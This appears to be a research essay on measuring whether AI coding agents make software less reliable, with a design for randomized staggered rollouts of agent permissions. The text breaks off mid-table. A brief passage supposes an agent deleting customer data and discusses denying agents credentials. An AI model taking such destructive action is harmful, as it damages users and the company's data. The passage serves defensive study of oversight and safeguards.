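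Their main reason is that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who did take part, 30–50% said they had withheld some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for four of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20%, but if the developer withholds two of those four, the trial measures 12.5%.

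A reanalysis of the data fits this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If most of the withheld tasks were like the latter, leaving them out lowered the average speed-up.

Timing was also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was running. Some were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

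The trial leaves out tasks that developers refuse to do by hand. Developers would probably leave such tasks almost entirely to an agent, so the trial would also miss any failures typical of that way of working.

Some developers told METR that their finished work differed when they used AI, for example in code quality or in how many tests they wrote. METR says this makes the time estimates harder to interpret, but it is also the detail of the trial most relevant to reliability. If a developer uses the time AI saves to write more tests, the trial shows no gain in speed even though the service may fail less often.

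METR has since tried other methods. Using 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, METR (2026) estimated that work with Claude Code was 1.5 to 13 times as fast as work without AI, and described this as a soft upper bound. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents estimated AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered how badly developers had judged their own speed in the first trial.

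METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids refusals by giving every participant AI. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If someone tested the finished scripts for faults, the same design could show whether newer models lead to fewer of them, but not whether people make fewer faults with AI than without it.

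### Heavy weeks and light weeks at Microsoft

In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Microsoft researchers Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) compared 16,223 of the company's engineers with themselves from week to week between February and December 2025. They chose this design because they considered it impractical to take Copilot away from engineers who already relied on it. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest weeks of Copilot use than in weeks without it, for the same time spent coding and browsing.

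Heilman and colleagues ran several tests of whether engineers use Copilot more in weeks when they are getting a lot done anyway. Use of Microsoft's AI in Word, Excel and similar programs had almost no association with pull requests, and an engineer's use of Copilot predicted only 1–2% more pull requests from teammates. Team deadlines and general enthusiasm for AI are therefore unlikely to explain the link between Copilot use and pull requests, but the researchers acknowledge that easier tasks might.

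Pull requests also rose unevenly with Copilot use. Weeks with 1 to 41 interactions had 21% more pull requests, while weeks with moderate use had 39% more and weeks with high use had 41% more. Heilman and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns. It could also mean that engineers tend to use Copilot, even a little, in weeks when they have straightforward code to write.

If the association is causal, the gain for the whole company is roughly 23%, weighting each level of Copilot use by its share of weeks. This is lower than the 40.5% because engineers used no Copilot in about a third of the weeks.

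The study did not measure reverts, defects or incidents. Its most relevant result is that the number of pull requests touching seven or more files rose the most, by 70% in the weeks of heaviest Copilot use. DORA's research links larger changes to more instability, so the extra output may be riskier than average. To measure that risk, someone would have to trace each failure to the pull request that caused it and assign it to the week when the engineer wrote the code. Adding an incident count to the weekly data would not be enough, because a fault merged in a week of heavy use may take down a service a month later, when the engineer is hardly using Copilot.

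### Whether the next developer pays for the speed

AI could also harm reliability slowly, by producing code that later developers struggle to understand and change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. The first group added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. New participants then each extended one of the resulting versions, assigned at random, without AI.

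In the first group, the median completion time was 30.7% lower for developers who used AI. For this task at least, the second group took about as long and produced code of about the same quality whether the first group's code they received had been written with or without AI.

The experiment took place in late 2024, before most developers used agents. Every version contained the same single feature, so the experiment tested whether AI-assisted code is harder to maintain when functionality is the same. It did not test what happens when AI leads a team to add three features instead of one. Borg and colleagues name excessive code and developers' declining understanding of it as risks that still need study. Their result is compatible with the open-source finding that codebases grew more complex after adoption mainly because they grew larger.

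### How far the failure rate has to fall

Higher output matters for reliability because more changes mean more chances of failure. If the number of changes rises by a fraction g, incidents caused by changes stay level only if the failure rate per change falls by

1 − 1 / (1 + g).

The table applies this to a service that used to have 20 failures from 1,000 changes. The gains in the table roughly match the increase at adoption in the company with the "2×" mandate, the increase in the heaviest weeks at Microsoft, and the mandate's target.

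| Rise in changes | Changes | Failures if the rate stays at 2% | Rate that keeps failures at 20 | Required fall in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,120 | 22 | 1.79% | 11% |
| 40% | 1,400 | 28 | 1.43% | 29% |
| 100% | 2,000 | 40 | 1.00% | 50% |

The required fall is 18% for Microsoft's company-wide gain of about 23%. For the field experiments it is 21%, but uncertainty about the output gain means it could be anywhere from 6% to 32%.

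Few studies report a failure rate to compare with these numbers. Google reverted AI-generated C++ changes about 10% less often than human-written ones. If failures were proportional to reverts and AI wrote every change, the lower rate would offset a rise of about 11% in the number of changes, but not a rise of 40%.

The required fall also depends on what one counts. Demirer and colleagues estimated the combined effect of completion tools and agents on several kinds of output from the same population of developers:

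| Output | Multiple of earlier level | Required fall in failures per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 94% |
| Commits | 2.8 | 64% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 60% |
| Releases | 1.3 | 23% |

Because each release now contains about 1.9 times as many pull requests, the last row requires about the same cut in faults per pull request as the row above, though it looks much easier to achieve. If a release used to contain ten pull requests, each with a 2% chance of a fault, its chance of failure was 18%. With 19 pull requests, that chance rises to 32%, although the code is no worse. Lowering it to the 14% that the last row requires means cutting faults per pull request by about 60%. It would therefore be a mistake to combine the rise in output from one row with the failure rate from another.

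Earlier research at Google found that changes cause 70% of incidents. At that share, 40% more changes with the same failure rate would raise total incidents by 28%. An agent could in principle offset this by preventing failures that don't come from changes, such as expired certificates, but it would have to prevent nearly all of them. Total downtime would also stay level if the average incident were 22% shorter.

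The extra changes companies make with agents may not give customers much more useful software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used engineering data from 718 firms and found that pull requests rose 23% after firms adopted agents. The number of resolved issues, a measure of work that has reached production, did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12%. If the failure rate per pull request stayed the same, a firm could have up to 23% more failures and little extra finished work. Keeping incidents level is therefore a less strict standard than it would be if the extra changes gave customers much more useful software.

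### Faster work and unchanged reverts

Faster work doesn't necessarily make software less reliable. A developer who finishes tasks sooner adds failures only if they use the saved time to make more changes and the failure rate falls by less than the break-even amount. The field experiments also give little support for a fixed link between speed and quality. The estimated increase in pull requests from Copilot was broadly similar at Microsoft and Accenture, but the build success rate clearly fell only at Accenture. That difference between the companies could be due to chance, since it is on the edge of statistical significance. METR's first trial doesn't show that slower work is safer either, because nobody counted the faults.

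AI can harm reliability even if the revert rate stays the same, because 40% more changes at the same rate means 40% more reverts. The rate would have to fall by 29% to keep the number of reverts level.

Agents can also add work and spending before code reaches production, which a revert rate doesn't measure. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews were longer and had more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. More revisions could mean that the code was worse, that reviewers were catching more of its faults, or both. At the company with the mandate, where the revert rate stayed flat, He and colleagues found that spending on Claude Code per pull request rose more than tenfold in nine months.

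### Whether saved time goes into tests and repairs

The best argument that higher productivity improves reliability is that a team can use the time it saves for tests and repairs rather than more changes. If AI lets a team merge 140 changes in the time it used to need for 100, it can keep merging 100 and have 29% of its time left. Because the number of changes stays the same, any fall in the failure rate reduces the number of failures. If the team merges 120, it has 14% of its time left, and the failure rate has to fall by 17% to keep the number of failures level.

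There is little evidence that teams do this. At the company with the mandate, pull requests for tests, dependency updates, documentation and cleanup grew at about the same rate as pull requests overall, so their share of output stayed about the same. That count excludes tests that developers included in feature pull requests. At Microsoft, engineers reviewed more of their colleagues' pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot more, which suggests that they did not write extra code at the expense of review. It is unknown whether they reviewed them as carefully.

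Surveys disagree about how much time AI saves developers. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by Atlassian, which sells software for development teams. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, and engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. METR's respondents, by contrast, thought AI's contribution to the value of their work had grown over roughly the same period. Atlassian's respondents may have become more realistic about their savings, or they may have spent more of the saved time correcting AI output, which would leave less time for writing new tests.

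Agents can also do maintenance. *Pomona* (2026) describes a tool at Bloomberg that scans a codebase for quality problems and opens small pull requests to fix them. In its first three months with one team, it produced 39 pull requests. The team merged or rejected 64% of them within four hours and 85% by the next business day. A team member started each repair by hand to limit the volume. The tool never got beyond the two highest priority levels, so many worthwhile repairs remained. The evaluation covered the pull requests and other developers' interest in the tool, but it did not measure software failures. With three pull requests a week, one team's incident log would be far too noisy to show an effect.

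## Designing a rollout that can answer the question

One team has too few incidents to show whether agents make its software less reliable, but a company with a hundred teams, or several smaller companies together, can find out. They have to introduce a new permission for agents in stages and choose at random which teams get it first. A company that can train and support only a few teams at a time would work in stages anyway, so choosing the order at random adds little burden.

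### Deciding what to vary

A control group without AI is no longer realistic. According to Anthropic, coding agents are active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025, and METR lost participants who refused to work without AI. A company can instead give every team the same agents and vary what the agents may do without a person's approval:

| Level | What the agent may do alone |
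|---|---|
| 1 | Open a pull request, which a person approves and deploys |
| 2 | Merge a few listed types of change, such as dependency updates |
| 3 | Merge any change that passes the automated checks |
| 4 | Merge and deploy |

The trial should compare two of these levels and keep everything else equal, including the model, the budget and the automated tests. If a vendor releases a better model halfway through, both groups should get it on the same day. Comparing level 1 with level 4 would probably show a larger effect that is easier to detect, but the company wouldn't know which permission caused it. The company should also log how long people in the control group spend on approvals. If they approve most pull requests within seconds, a finding of no difference would show only that such quick approvals add little.

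Meta has tried something close to level 3. In spring 2026 it let some engineers merge AI-generated changes without prior review by a colleague if the author vouched for the change and an AI system found no serious problem in it. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik et al., 2026) reports that engineers later reverted 0.33% of these changes, compared with 0.17% of standard ones, and that nobody had attributed a defect to any change merged this way.

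The doubled revert rate is hard to interpret. Teams opted in, authors completed the process for only 37% of eligible changes, and the AI system was meant to filter out the risky ones. Maddila and colleagues call the rate acceptable for an early-access system, but they don't give the number of self-reviewed changes, and one revert among 300 changes would give the same 0.33%. Even with a known baseline, a study would need about 5,400 such changes to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. Meta could have learned more by randomly choosing which teams got the option and counting every failure in both groups.

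Partial use would still have made the effect harder to detect. Suppose the option raises failures by 50% wherever authors use it, and they use it for 37% of their work. The team's failures then rise by 18.5%, and detecting that rise takes about six times as many incidents as detecting a 50% rise.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) addresses the same problem in customer service at Alibaba, which gave randomly chosen staff access to an AI assistant. Not everyone used it, and staff with high customer ratings may have been less inclined to, so comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. The researchers therefore used only the variation in usage that came from the random assignment of access. In the simplest case, this means dividing the effect of access by the difference in use between the two groups, here 18.5% / 0.37 = 50%.

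The division is valid only if access affects outcomes solely through use. That may not hold in software, because reviewers with fewer pull requests to approve may check the rest more carefully. The primary result should therefore be the intention-to-treat effect, which compares teams by the access the lottery gave them, regardless of how much they used it.

### Choosing the unit

Randomizing individual changes would give the largest sample, but changes made with and without agents would then share reviewers and run in the same service. Many incidents also can't be traced to one change. Randomizing whole teams avoids most of these problems. If several teams deploy the same service, it is better to randomize by service, and if they also share reviewers and on-call staff, it may be necessary to randomize by product area.

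A company can use its own logs to choose the boundaries. It might start with teams, then merge any two that share an on-call rota, deploy the same service or do more than a tenth of each other's reviews. Teams will reorganise during the trial, so each service should stay in the group it belonged to on the day of the draw.

Larger units keep more of the side effects within a single unit but leave fewer units to compare. An area with ten teams has ten times as many incidents as one team, but a single reorganisation or failing database can affect all ten, so the area provides less evidence than ten separate teams would.

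### How many incidents it takes

Suppose the two groups are the same size, the control group has C incidents and the true ratio of exposed to control incidents is r. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard error of the logarithm of the measured ratio is √(1/C + 1/(rC)). For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the logarithm of r has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. This gives

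C = (2.8 / ln r)² × (1 + 1/r).

The last two columns assume that a team normally has one incident every two months.

| True rise | Control incidents | Exposed incidents | Team-months per group | Team-months per group if the variance is twice the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,650 | 1,810 | 3,300 | 6,600 |
| 20% | 430 | 520 | 860 | 1,720 |
| 50% | 80 | 120 | 160 | 320 |
| 100% | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

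A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, but incident counts usually vary more, because one fault can cause several incidents and some services are more fragile than others. If the variance is twice the mean, detecting a 20% rise takes 3,440 team-months across the two groups, or 143 teams for two years. Few companies could do this alone. About 50 teams could detect a 50% rise in a year, even with the extra variance.

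Before committing, the company should check these figures on last year's records by picking pretend start dates, adding 20% more incidents after each one, and counting how often the planned analysis detects the increase.

Companies can also pool their results. A firm with 40 teams has 480 team-months a year. Four such firms could detect a 20% rise in a year if their incident counts were Poisson, and seven or eight could if the counts had twice that variance. Each firm should hold its own lottery and compare only its own teams. The firms can then define incidents differently, as long as each applies one definition to both of its groups.

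How well pooled results generalize depends on how much the effect varies between firms. With four firms, the calculation above gives 80% power to detect an average rise of 20% in those four. If the true effect varies between firms with a standard deviation of about 15%, the power to detect a rise in firms generally is only about 45%. Increasing that power would take more firms, since more incidents from the same four would hardly help.

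A trial that counts smaller, more frequent failures can finish sooner. If each team's service has five short failures a month, a group reaches 430 failures in 86 team-months, so a firm with 40 teams, 20 in each group, needs a little over four months. But short failures tend to come in bursts, and if the variance of the counts is four times the mean, the trial takes 17 months.

Reverts are sometimes too rare to help. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted 1.1% of commits by Claude Code, several times Meta's baseline of 0.17%. Collecting 430 reverts takes about 39,000 changes at the higher rate and 253,000 at the lower one. A team that merges 100 changes a month would have about one revert a month at the higher rate and one every six months at the lower. At the lower rate, incidents would be more frequent than reverts.

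Counting smaller failures is also useful only if their rate rises and falls with the rate of serious ones. For example, agents might cause 20% more short failures but no more long outages, because automated rollback works well. The rate of short failures is therefore better as an early warning than as the basis for the final conclusion.

### Drawing the start dates

Suppose a company has 120 teams and randomly divides them into five groups of 24. Every three months another group gets the new permission, and the last group waits until the year is over.

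| Months | Teams with the permission | Teams waiting | Information compared with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 24 | 96 | 64% |
| 4–6 | 48 | 72 | 96% |
| 7–9 | 72 | 48 | 96% |
| 10–12 | 96 | 24 | 64% |

The information from each month is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the share of teams with the permission, so it is largest when half the teams have it. The schedule averages 80% of the information an even split would provide. With one incident per team every two months, it could detect a rise of about 25% if incident counts are Poisson, or about 36% if their variance is twice the mean. Detecting a 20% rise would take about 180 teams in the first case and 360 in the second. An even split from the first day would be more precise, but it would expose 60 teams at once to a permission that may be harmful.

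If the last 24 teams also received the permission in month 10, the final quarter would add nothing to the comparison, so the company should delay their access for as long as it can. The lottery should exclude teams that already had the permission in a pilot.

A simple random draw can put the three most fragile services into the first wave. To prevent this, the company can sort the teams into bands by last year's incidents and draw separately within each band. Or a computer can generate thousands of possible draws, discard those in which the groups' past incidents differ by more than a set amount, and pick one of the rest at random. *Designing a stepped wedge trial*, a guide for medical researchers, notes that most trials use simple randomisation, although these refinements are often feasible.

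Somebody with no stake in the result should make the draw, and managers must not swap teams afterwards. A team that knows its date months ahead may hold back risky changes until then. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* describes hiding the dates from participants as ideal, but acknowledges that they may want time to prepare. Two weeks' notice seems a fair compromise for a software team.

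### Why a lottery beats letting teams choose

When teams choose their own dates, difference-in-differences depends on parallel trends, which growth or a recent crisis can upset and nobody can verify. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, begin instead from the assumption that every way of assigning the start dates is equally likely. If N teams fall into groups of sizes N₁, N₂ and so on, each possible assignment has the probability

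(N₁! × N₂! × …) / N!.

Assuming that start dates are random is stronger than assuming parallel trends, but a company can make it true by assigning the dates by lottery. Athey and Imbens show that ordinary difference-in-differences then gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average of the effects of different start dates. They separately assume that teams don't react before their start date and that one team's permission doesn't affect another team, which no lottery can guarantee. Reducing the treatment to yes or no also requires that the length of exposure doesn't matter, which they call a much stronger assumption.

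A lottery also removes the need to choose whether trends should be parallel in counts or in ratios. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, point out that without random timing, the parallel trends assumption usually depends on that choice. With a lottery, the groups have the same expected incidents on any scale until the first wave starts, and any difference before then is due to chance.

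Random timing also allows a more precise estimate. With two periods and one wave, Roth and Sant'Anna consider estimates of the form

effect = (difference between groups after) − β × (difference between groups before).

Difference-in-differences sets β to 1. When a lottery assigns the teams, the expected difference between groups before the rollout is zero, so any fixed β gives an unbiased estimate, and the analyst can choose the β that minimizes variance. If incident counts have the same variance in both periods, the best β is the correlation between a team's count before the rollout and its count after. The table shows the variance of each estimate relative to one that ignores the earlier counts.

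| Correlation between before and after | β = 0 | β = 1 | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

A team with six incidents a year may well have three or nine the next year by luck, so the correlation between one year's count and the next is often low. When it is low, subtracting the whole difference between the groups before the rollout adds more noise than it removes.

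Roth and Sant'Anna applied their method to a training programme that Chicago's police introduced at random dates. Complaints against officers, like incidents, are unwanted events that somebody has to report. The original study had found large falls in complaints and in the use of force, but Roth and Sant'Anna discovered a statistical error that had inflated these estimates. A corrected analysis with Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator found no significant effect on complaints and could rule out only reductions larger than 33%. Roth and Sant'Anna's method, applied to the same rollout, ruled out reductions larger than 13%. Its standard errors were 1.4 to 8.4 times smaller, depending on the outcome.

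A lottery also allows a test that needs no assumption about how incidents are distributed. The analyst calculates the effect, then reassigns the start dates thousands of times in ways the lottery could have produced, recalculating the effect each time. If 2% of the reshuffled results are at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is 0.02.

With too few units, this test cannot produce a significant result. With eight product areas, four early and four late, there are 70 possible draws, and the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With six areas, split evenly, there are only 20 draws and the smallest p-value is 0.1, so even a tenfold rise in incidents would not be significant at the 5% level.

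### Stepped-wedge trials in medicine

Medical researchers call this kind of rollout a stepped-wedge trial. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, define it as one in which groups of participants start an intervention in random order until all have received it. They reviewed 12 studies and gave two main reasons for using the design. Researchers may expect the intervention to do more good than harm, which makes it hard to justify withholding it altogether. They may also be unable to deliver it everywhere at once.

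*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* is stricter about the first reason, and finds no ethical justification for delaying some groups if measurement is the main purpose and nobody seriously doubts the benefit. If the rollout has to happen in phases anyway, the design is a valid option and gives better evidence than most non-randomised evaluations. Agent permissions fit the second case, and there is also real doubt about whether they help.

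The same article calls a comparison vertical if it is between exposed and waiting groups in the same period, and horizontal if it is between a group and its own past. Only vertical comparisons preserve the benefit of the lottery. In the schedule for 120 teams, the exposed team-months come on average three months later than the unexposed ones. If incidents were rising by 2% a month for other reasons, and the analysis didn't account for the calendar, the permission would appear to raise incidents by about 6% even if it had no effect.

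Some published trials have made this mistake. *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* examined ten analyses from 2010 to 2014. All ten used both kinds of comparison, but one did not allow for trends over time, and most assumed the effect was the same in every group. *Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa* reviewed 85 reports and found that 71 gave a sample size calculation, but only 59 allowed for the similarity of people in the same group. Only 47 reported concealing the order of the groups.

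Switching agents' permission to merge code on and off every few weeks would be a poor substitute for staggered start dates. A service keeps the code that agents merged last month, so removing the permission does not return the team to its earlier state. In some medical trials, by contrast, each patient receives either the old treatment or the new one, and a later patient starts afresh.

### Fixing the analysis and hiding the groups

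Before the draw, the company should expand its written definition of the primary outcome to include the estimator and the few subgroups it will examine. The analyst can write the code in advance, and a second analyst should check it, since the error in the Chicago study was found only on reanalysis.

Besides the total number of failures, the company will want to know how many came from changes that an agent merged alone. People who know which teams have the permission may look harder for the agent's part in an incident. The company can hide the groups from the graders as follows:

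1. An editor who takes no part in the grading removes the names of teams and tools from each incident report, and any mention of who approved the change.
2. Two graders separately record the severity, whether a change caused the incident and whether a careful reviewer would probably have caught it.
3. Each grader also guesses whether the service had the permission.
4. A third grader, equally uninformed, settles disagreements.

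If the groups are equal in size and graders guess the group correctly about half the time, that suggests the editing worked. If they are right 80% of the time, their grades may reflect their opinions of agents. Some reports will always reveal the group, because the lack of a human reviewer is part of what happened.

### When one team's agents affect another team

A faulty change to a shared library can break services for both the teams with the permission and the control teams, which makes the permission look less harmful than it is. Shared reviewers can bias the comparison the other way, because if teams with the permission need fewer approvals, reviewers have more time for the control teams and may catch more of their faults.

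| What spills over | Exposed team | Control team | Measured effect | Effect of giving it to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 10 | +2 | +2 |
| Library faults add one incident per team now, and would add two if everyone had the permission | 13 | 11 | +2 | +4 |
| Reviewers with more time prevent one incident per control team | 12 | 9 | +3 | +2 |

Shared on-call staff can also spread harm between the groups, because an engineer who was up all night with an exposed service may take longer to repair a control service the next morning. Separate rotas for the two groups would prevent this, and larger units would reduce all three kinds of interference. The company can also identify many of the library faults by recording both the service where a fault began and the service where users noticed it.

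To measure interference directly, a company can hold two lotteries. The first decides whether none, half or all of the teams in each product area get the permission. The second picks which teams get it in the areas assigned half. In those areas, the teams still waiting differ from teams in areas without the permission only by chance and by spillover from neighbouring teams. Comparing areas where all teams have the permission with areas where none do gives the effect of a full rollout, including interference within an area.

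Measuring interference this way takes a lot of data. With 12 areas of ten teams each, and four areas at each level, the comparison is between 20 waiting teams and 40. In a year, the smallest rise it could detect would be about a third at best, and larger if the areas differ from one another. Most companies would do better to choose units that share little.

### Effects that outlast the waves

Some harm may take years to appear, for example if engineers gradually stop understanding code they no longer review. In the schedule above, only the first 24 teams have the permission for a full year before the late group gets it. The analyst should report the effect by time since the start date, because an average over the year gives most weight to the early months.

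The lottery remains useful after everyone has the permission. Athey and Imbens, like Roth and Sant'Anna, build their estimates from the effect of starting on one date rather than another. In the second year, the first group has had the permission for a year longer than the late group, and only chance decided which teams were in each group. If the first group has more incidents, longer exposure is harmful. If both groups have the same number, the effect may have levelled off or may need more than two years to appear.

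With 24 teams in each group, a year of this comparison could detect a rise of about 36%, or 53% if the variance is twice the mean. The company therefore gains more from large first and last groups than from adding waves between them.

### Stopping early

A company that sees incidents climbing in the first wave won't want to wait a year. But if it runs a test after each quarter and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, a harmless permission has about a 13% chance of failing one of the four tests. Medical trials often stop early only if the p-value is below 0.001, which leaves the final test almost unaffected.

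The 24 exposed teams would normally have 36 incidents in the first quarter, and would need about 60 to trigger that stopping rule. A company that cares more about avoiding harm than about getting a clear result can set a lower threshold, as long as it does so in advance and accepts more false alarms. If it stops the rollout, its estimate of the harm will probably be too high, because a chance excess of incidents makes stopping more likely.

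The company needs a separate rule for single serious incidents. If an agent deletes customer data, the company should suspend the permission and investigate without waiting for any test. It should keep counting incidents in both groups, because dropping the teams that had a disaster would make the permission look safer than it is.

### Failures too rare to measure

A trial of this size cannot measure how often the worst failures happen. By the end of the year, the 120 teams in the example have accumulated 60 team-years with the permission. If none of them has had a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about three per 60 team-years, or one per 20. A company with 120 such teams could still expect up to six catastrophes a year.

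Suppose a catastrophe normally happens once in 1,000 team-years and the permission doubles that rate. Detecting the increase would take about 25,000 team-years in each group, far more than ten or twenty firms could provide by pooling their data. Companies therefore have to limit such failures in other ways, such as denying agents the credentials to delete backups and testing agents on copies of the live system. A trial that finds no rise in ordinary incidents does not justify removing these safeguards.

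### Outages of AI services

Outside events sometimes cut off people's access to AI at times they didn't choose. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used ChatGPT outages to study learning. The researchers took the outage times from OpenAI's status page and calculated how many seconds of each outage fell between a student's first and last attempt at a question. They used this overlap to predict how closely the student's answer resembled ChatGPT's, then related the predicted resemblance to the grade.

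A software company could compare code changes that developers worked on during an AI outage with changes by the same teams at the same hour in other weeks, and follow both for a month. The timing of the outage is outside the developers' control, but they still choose how to respond to it. Briefly's *Claude outages lay bare software developers' growing reliance on AI*, a summary of a news report, quotes a developer who turned to non-coding tasks when Claude went down. If developers postpone difficult work until the service returns, the changes they make during the outage will be unusually easy.

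Other developers switch to a rival's model. Suppose 30% of the work waits, 50% moves to another model and people do 20% by hand. Then only two in seven of the changes made during the outage are written without AI. Even if all the changes were equally difficult, the comparison would show less than a third of the effect of working without AI. An outage at a cloud provider can take down the company's own product along with the AI service, and the product's failure would then look like an effect of losing AI.

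In any case, outages are too short for a study to detect a moderate effect. If they cover 50 of a year's 2,000 working hours and changes cause 70% of incidents, the 120 teams would have only about 13 incidents a year from changes made during outages.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban late that month. Researchers can compare Italian developers with developers in neighbouring countries before and after the ban. Three papers have done so, with different results:

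| Paper | Control countries | Period | Main result in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Austria, France | About two weeks | Releases fell by about 50% for two working days |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Austria, France, Spain | Eight working days | No overall change in output |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | France, Portugal | Four months | Productivity fell by 6.4% |

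The large fall reported in the first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), appeared only in releases, and only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Those users' total activity didn't change significantly. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced that version, followed more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced users became more productive without ChatGPT. Project owners also accepted a larger share of their pull requests.

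Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, argue that a few days is too short a period to show effects on software development. They followed 88,022 users for the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks it lasted and the four weeks after it. They found that ChatGPT helped novices' productivity most, nearly the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded.

The large number of users makes these results look more certain than they are, because the ban happened once, in one country. Anything else that affected Italian developers that April would look like an effect of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested two periods without a ban, including the week before Easter 2022, and found almost no effects. That is reassuring, but the tests cover only two of the many weeks in which something else could have affected developers.

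Switching to other tools weakens the comparison further. GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard all remained available in Italy, and Kreitmeir and Raschky saw a jump in the use of tools that get around such blocks, so they suggest that their estimates are a lower bound. Bonabi and colleagues tested for switching and concluded that it made little difference to their estimates. Either way, the ban can be used to measure only the effect of losing one chatbot among several, and none of the papers counted incidents.

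### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 is more recent and involved agents. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a few partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

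Access to Fable 5 ended abruptly. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent it a message about once a minute, and the replies stopped at 6:59 p.m. Pacific time. Researchers could compare teams that had been using Fable 5 with teams that had not, before, during and after the suspension. No team chose the date of the suspension, but each had chosen whether to use the model. At businesses that used GitHub Copilot, for example, an administrator had to turn Fable 5 on because it was off by default (GitHub, 2026).

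Such a comparison would be weak evidence about agents as a whole, because developers could carry on with another model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* stressed that its other models were unaffected, and Willison's log includes an error message with instructions to switch to Opus 4.8. Traffic figures suggest that most users did switch to another model. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* (2026) analysed OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Anthropic's weekly traffic there fell by only about 5% between the week of the release and the last full week of the suspension.

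Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's traffic fell from 20.7% to 17.6%, while the Chinese company Z.ai's share rose from zero to 6.7%. But Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June, four days after the suspension began, so some developers would probably have tried it anyway. A change in failures that month could have come from losing Fable 5, gaining GLM-5.2 or the disruption of switching.

The periods before and after the suspension are also poor baselines. Developers had used Fable 5 for only three days beforehand, which was too little time to merge many changes made with it, let alone see whether they failed. The version that returned in July had a new safety filter, which blocked harmless coding requests more often and sent them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also limited many subscribers' use of it.

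Even without these problems, 18 days is too short. If 120 teams had used Fable 5 and another 120 had not, each group would normally have about 36 incidents in that time, enough to detect only a rise of about 80% or more. A company could learn more from the next withdrawal by logging which model worked on each change and randomly assigning teams in advance either to switch their agents to another model or to hand the agents' work back to people.

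## Agents that repair builds and respond to incidents

Agents can also change reliability after a fault exists, by repairing failed builds and responding to alerts. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, describe how Google's first-responder agent, AI Operator, handles an alert:

1. It reads the alert and runs several investigations in parallel, checking logs and dependent services.
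2. It tests possible causes, guided by examples of how experts investigated similar incidents.
3. It picks a fix. For minor incidents it applies the fix itself, and for critical operations it asks an engineer to approve.
4. It waits to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it doesn't.
5. If it can't find the cause, or the case is outside its limits, it passes its notes to an engineer.

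Other companies give their agents less freedom. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an agent investigates failures in the company's build and deployment systems, and most of its fixes are pull requests for the on-call engineer to review. Both kinds of agent can shorten failures and prevent some by acting on a weak signal before users notice anything.

### Easy incidents and hard ones

Average recovery time is a poor measure of these agents because they mostly take the easy incidents. Suppose a company has 60 easy incidents that take 10 minutes each and 40 hard ones that take 120 minutes each. An agent that handled only the easy ones would average 10 minutes, compared with 54 minutes across all the incidents, even if it was no faster than an engineer.

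| Arrangement | Recorded incidents | Average recovery time | Average for people | Total downtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 100 | 54 min | 54 min | 5,400 min |
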